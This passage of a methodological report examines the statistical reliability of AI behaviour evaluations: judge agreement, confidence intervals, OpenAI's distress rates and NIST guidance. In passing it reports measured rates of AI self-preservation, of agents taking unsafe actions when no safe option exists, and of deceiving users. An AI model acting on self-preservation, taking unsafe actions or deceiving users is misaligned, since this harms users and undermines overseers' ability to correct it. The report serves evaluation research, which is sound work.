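This test supports the judge more strongly than the correlation does. If the judge's error rates are the same on both versions, J is at least as large as the difference between the raw rates, because the true difference can't be more than 100 points. For the behaviour about objects, the rates were near 0% for the unaltered model and about 70% for the altered one, which implies a J of at least about 0.7. The rate near 0% also means the judge hardly ever flagged the unaltered model's harmless conversations.

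But a model told to act strangely may do so blatantly, and the judge could still miss subtler cases in ordinary models.

The closest figure to an error rate for Petrova and Burden's judge is its 70% agreement (35 of 50 transcripts, Wilson interval 56% to 81%) on three categories: pass (4 or 5), borderline (3) and fail (1 or 2). Confusing a borderline response with a failure lowers this agreement but doesn't change the published pass rate, so agreement on passing alone may be higher than 70%. The study doesn't report that figure. The judge was within one point of the average human score for 84% of transcripts, but a one-point difference can turn a pass (4) into a borderline (3).

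Shang and colleagues give a Wilson interval of 68.7% to 86.0% for the 66 matches in 84 cases. The interval applies to a sample with this mix of easy and difficult cases, so the weighted agreement could lie outside it. Their validation table also doesn't divide the 18 mismatches into false flags, which raise the measured unsafe rate, and misses, which lower it.

A smaller mismatch is that the 78.6% is for a panel of five judges, but only three of them scored the benchmark. Across all three kinds of label, the published percentages imply that the five-judge panel matched people on 173 of 226 samples and the three-judge panel on 174 of 233, so the change probably made little difference.

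Both studies also checked whether judges favour their own developer's models. This matters especially for Petrova and Burden, because Claude models rank first and second under their Claude judge. They report negligible favouritism. Shang and colleagues took the outputs of four models whose developers also had a judge on the panel, and replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The share of actions labelled safe changed by at most 2.0 points. The closest frontier and open-weight models were 12.9 points apart, so a 2.0-point effect from favouritism couldn't explain the gap.

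### What the error bars cover

The error bars on Bloom's rates show the standard deviation over three suites of 100 conversations. This measures how much the rate varies between suites, not how uncertain the average is. If the suites' rates roughly follow a bell curve, bars extending one standard deviation either side of the average contain the long-run rate about 77% of the time. They would have to be about 2.5 times as long to contain it 95% of the time, because three values give only a rough estimate of the variation.

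The error bars are most misleading near zero. If none of the 300 conversations shows the behaviour, the standard deviation is zero and the bar disappears, but the true elicitation rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%. Pooling the three suites is simpler and usually more informative. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's self-preservation rate of 0.10, or about 30 of 300 conversations, gives a Wilson interval of 7.1% to 13.9%, assuming the conversations are independent and the judge's labels are correct.

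It also holds only for one configuration of the tool. Gupta and colleagues advise always citing the rates with that configuration, because they found that some settings change the results a lot. One altered model scored about 6 points higher than its unaltered version when other models ran the conversations, but only about 1 point higher when GPT-5 ran them. Rankings of four Claude models by how much they favoured themselves were fairly stable when the number of examples or the length of the conversation changed, but less stable when the evaluator's reasoning effort changed.

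Petrova and Burden report pass rates without intervals. Claude 4.5 Sonnet is first with 90.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus second with 89.9%, a difference of about one scenario in 904. The 95% Wilson interval for Sonnet is about 88% to 92%. The paper reports that 216 of the 276 pairs of models differ significantly in their scores after a Bonferroni correction, and warns that neighbours in the middle of the ranking are often too close to separate. Results for single behaviours are less certain, since 904 scenarios divided among 37 behaviours is about 24 each. By the same type of interval, a model that passed all 24 could have a true pass rate as low as 86%.

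AURA-Eval handles related prompts best. Its 1,249 items are variations on 157 original records, so Shang and colleagues calculated intervals by resampling whole records with all their variations. The frontier models' rate of unsafe actions was 5.4% to 7.4% in scenarios where the agent could carry out the request safely and 26.8% to 40.0% in scenarios where it couldn't. All 20 models had a higher rate when the agent couldn't carry out the request safely, and every interval for the difference excluded zero.

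Those intervals leave out the judges' errors, so the exact rates are less secure than the finding that models act less safely when no safe way exists. That finding is fairly secure because the errors would have to differ greatly between the two kinds of scenario to create such a large gap on their own.

### Rates in real use

OpenAI's post estimates how often signs of distress appear in real conversations:

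| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

OpenAI does not report uncertainty intervals, the number of messages examined, or the sensitivity or precision of the detection system. But it warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change such low figures, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop.

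The clinicians' agreement of 71% to 77% doesn't help here, because they were rating ChatGPT's responses, not looking for distress in users' messages.

Checking the percentages would require reading many messages. Even if reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged messages and found no signs of psychosis or mania, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.1%, ten times the published rate.

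OpenAI also reports how much ChatGPT's responses improved, and the size of the improvement depends on the measure. For mental health conversations:

| Measure | Compared with | Reduction in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real traffic | GPT-5, August version | 65% |
| Clinicians' ratings (677 responses) | GPT-4o | 39% |
| Automatic grading | GPT-5, August version | about 90% |

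The last figure comes from scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where language models graded 27.3% of responses as acceptable for the August version and 92.6% for the new version. The three measures use different conversations, labellers or comparison models, so they can all be right.

However, the automatic figure may be high partly because OpenAI built that test around cases that its existing models handled badly. If responses vary between attempts, some of those failures happened by chance, and even an unchanged model would do better the second time. That can't by itself explain a rise from 27% to 93%, but it probably contributed. OpenAI says that the error rates on this test don't represent ordinary traffic.

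The reductions for real traffic and for the clinicians' ratings are reported without the underlying rates. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Measuring the second fall with the same relative precision would take about ten times as many labelled responses.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST is drafting voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a first public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It focuses mainly on what models can do, but says that many of its practices also apply to other properties of their behaviour. NIST has already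 published AI 800-3, on the statistics of benchmark scores.

NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2, and a July 2026 document that builds on it still links to the first draft. A newer NIST document, the draft AI 200-2, describes how organisations can design their own evaluations. Its comment period ran until 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

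The July document is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and several of its requests apply directly to automatic judges:

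- Decide explicitly whether automatic grading suits the thing being measured, because it can steer evaluators towards whatever is easy to score.
- Check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and look for bias in its labels.
- Consider several judges or scoring guides, measures of agreement between raters, and prediction-powered inference.
- Use separate data for adjusting the evaluation and for the final result.
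- Report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals.
- Keep the judge's logs as well as the tested model's, with the model version and settings.

But the document excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes refusal testing and tests of AI agents, although it says many of its practices apply to agents too. All four of the published evaluations above therefore fall at least partly outside its scope. The advice on judges does not depend on whether the label is "correct answer" or "deceived the user", so evaluators of behaviour can reasonably follow it anyway.

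The document doesn't say how many responses people should label or how much agreement is enough, so evaluators will have to decide that themselves. As a starting point for adjusting prompts and settings, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final result, while noting that the absolute numbers matter more. For a judge of a rare behaviour, that split would leave too few items for the final test. If the evaluators in the invented example set aside a quarter of their 400 reviewed responses, the final test would include about 50 unflagged responses, with an average of only half a missed case among them.

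A sample with extra difficult cases can still meet the request for a "representative" sample if the evaluators draw at random within each group and apply sampling weights. Taken literally, the word would rule out the samples for Bloom, Pressure Reveals Character and AURA-Eval, which included such cases for good reasons.
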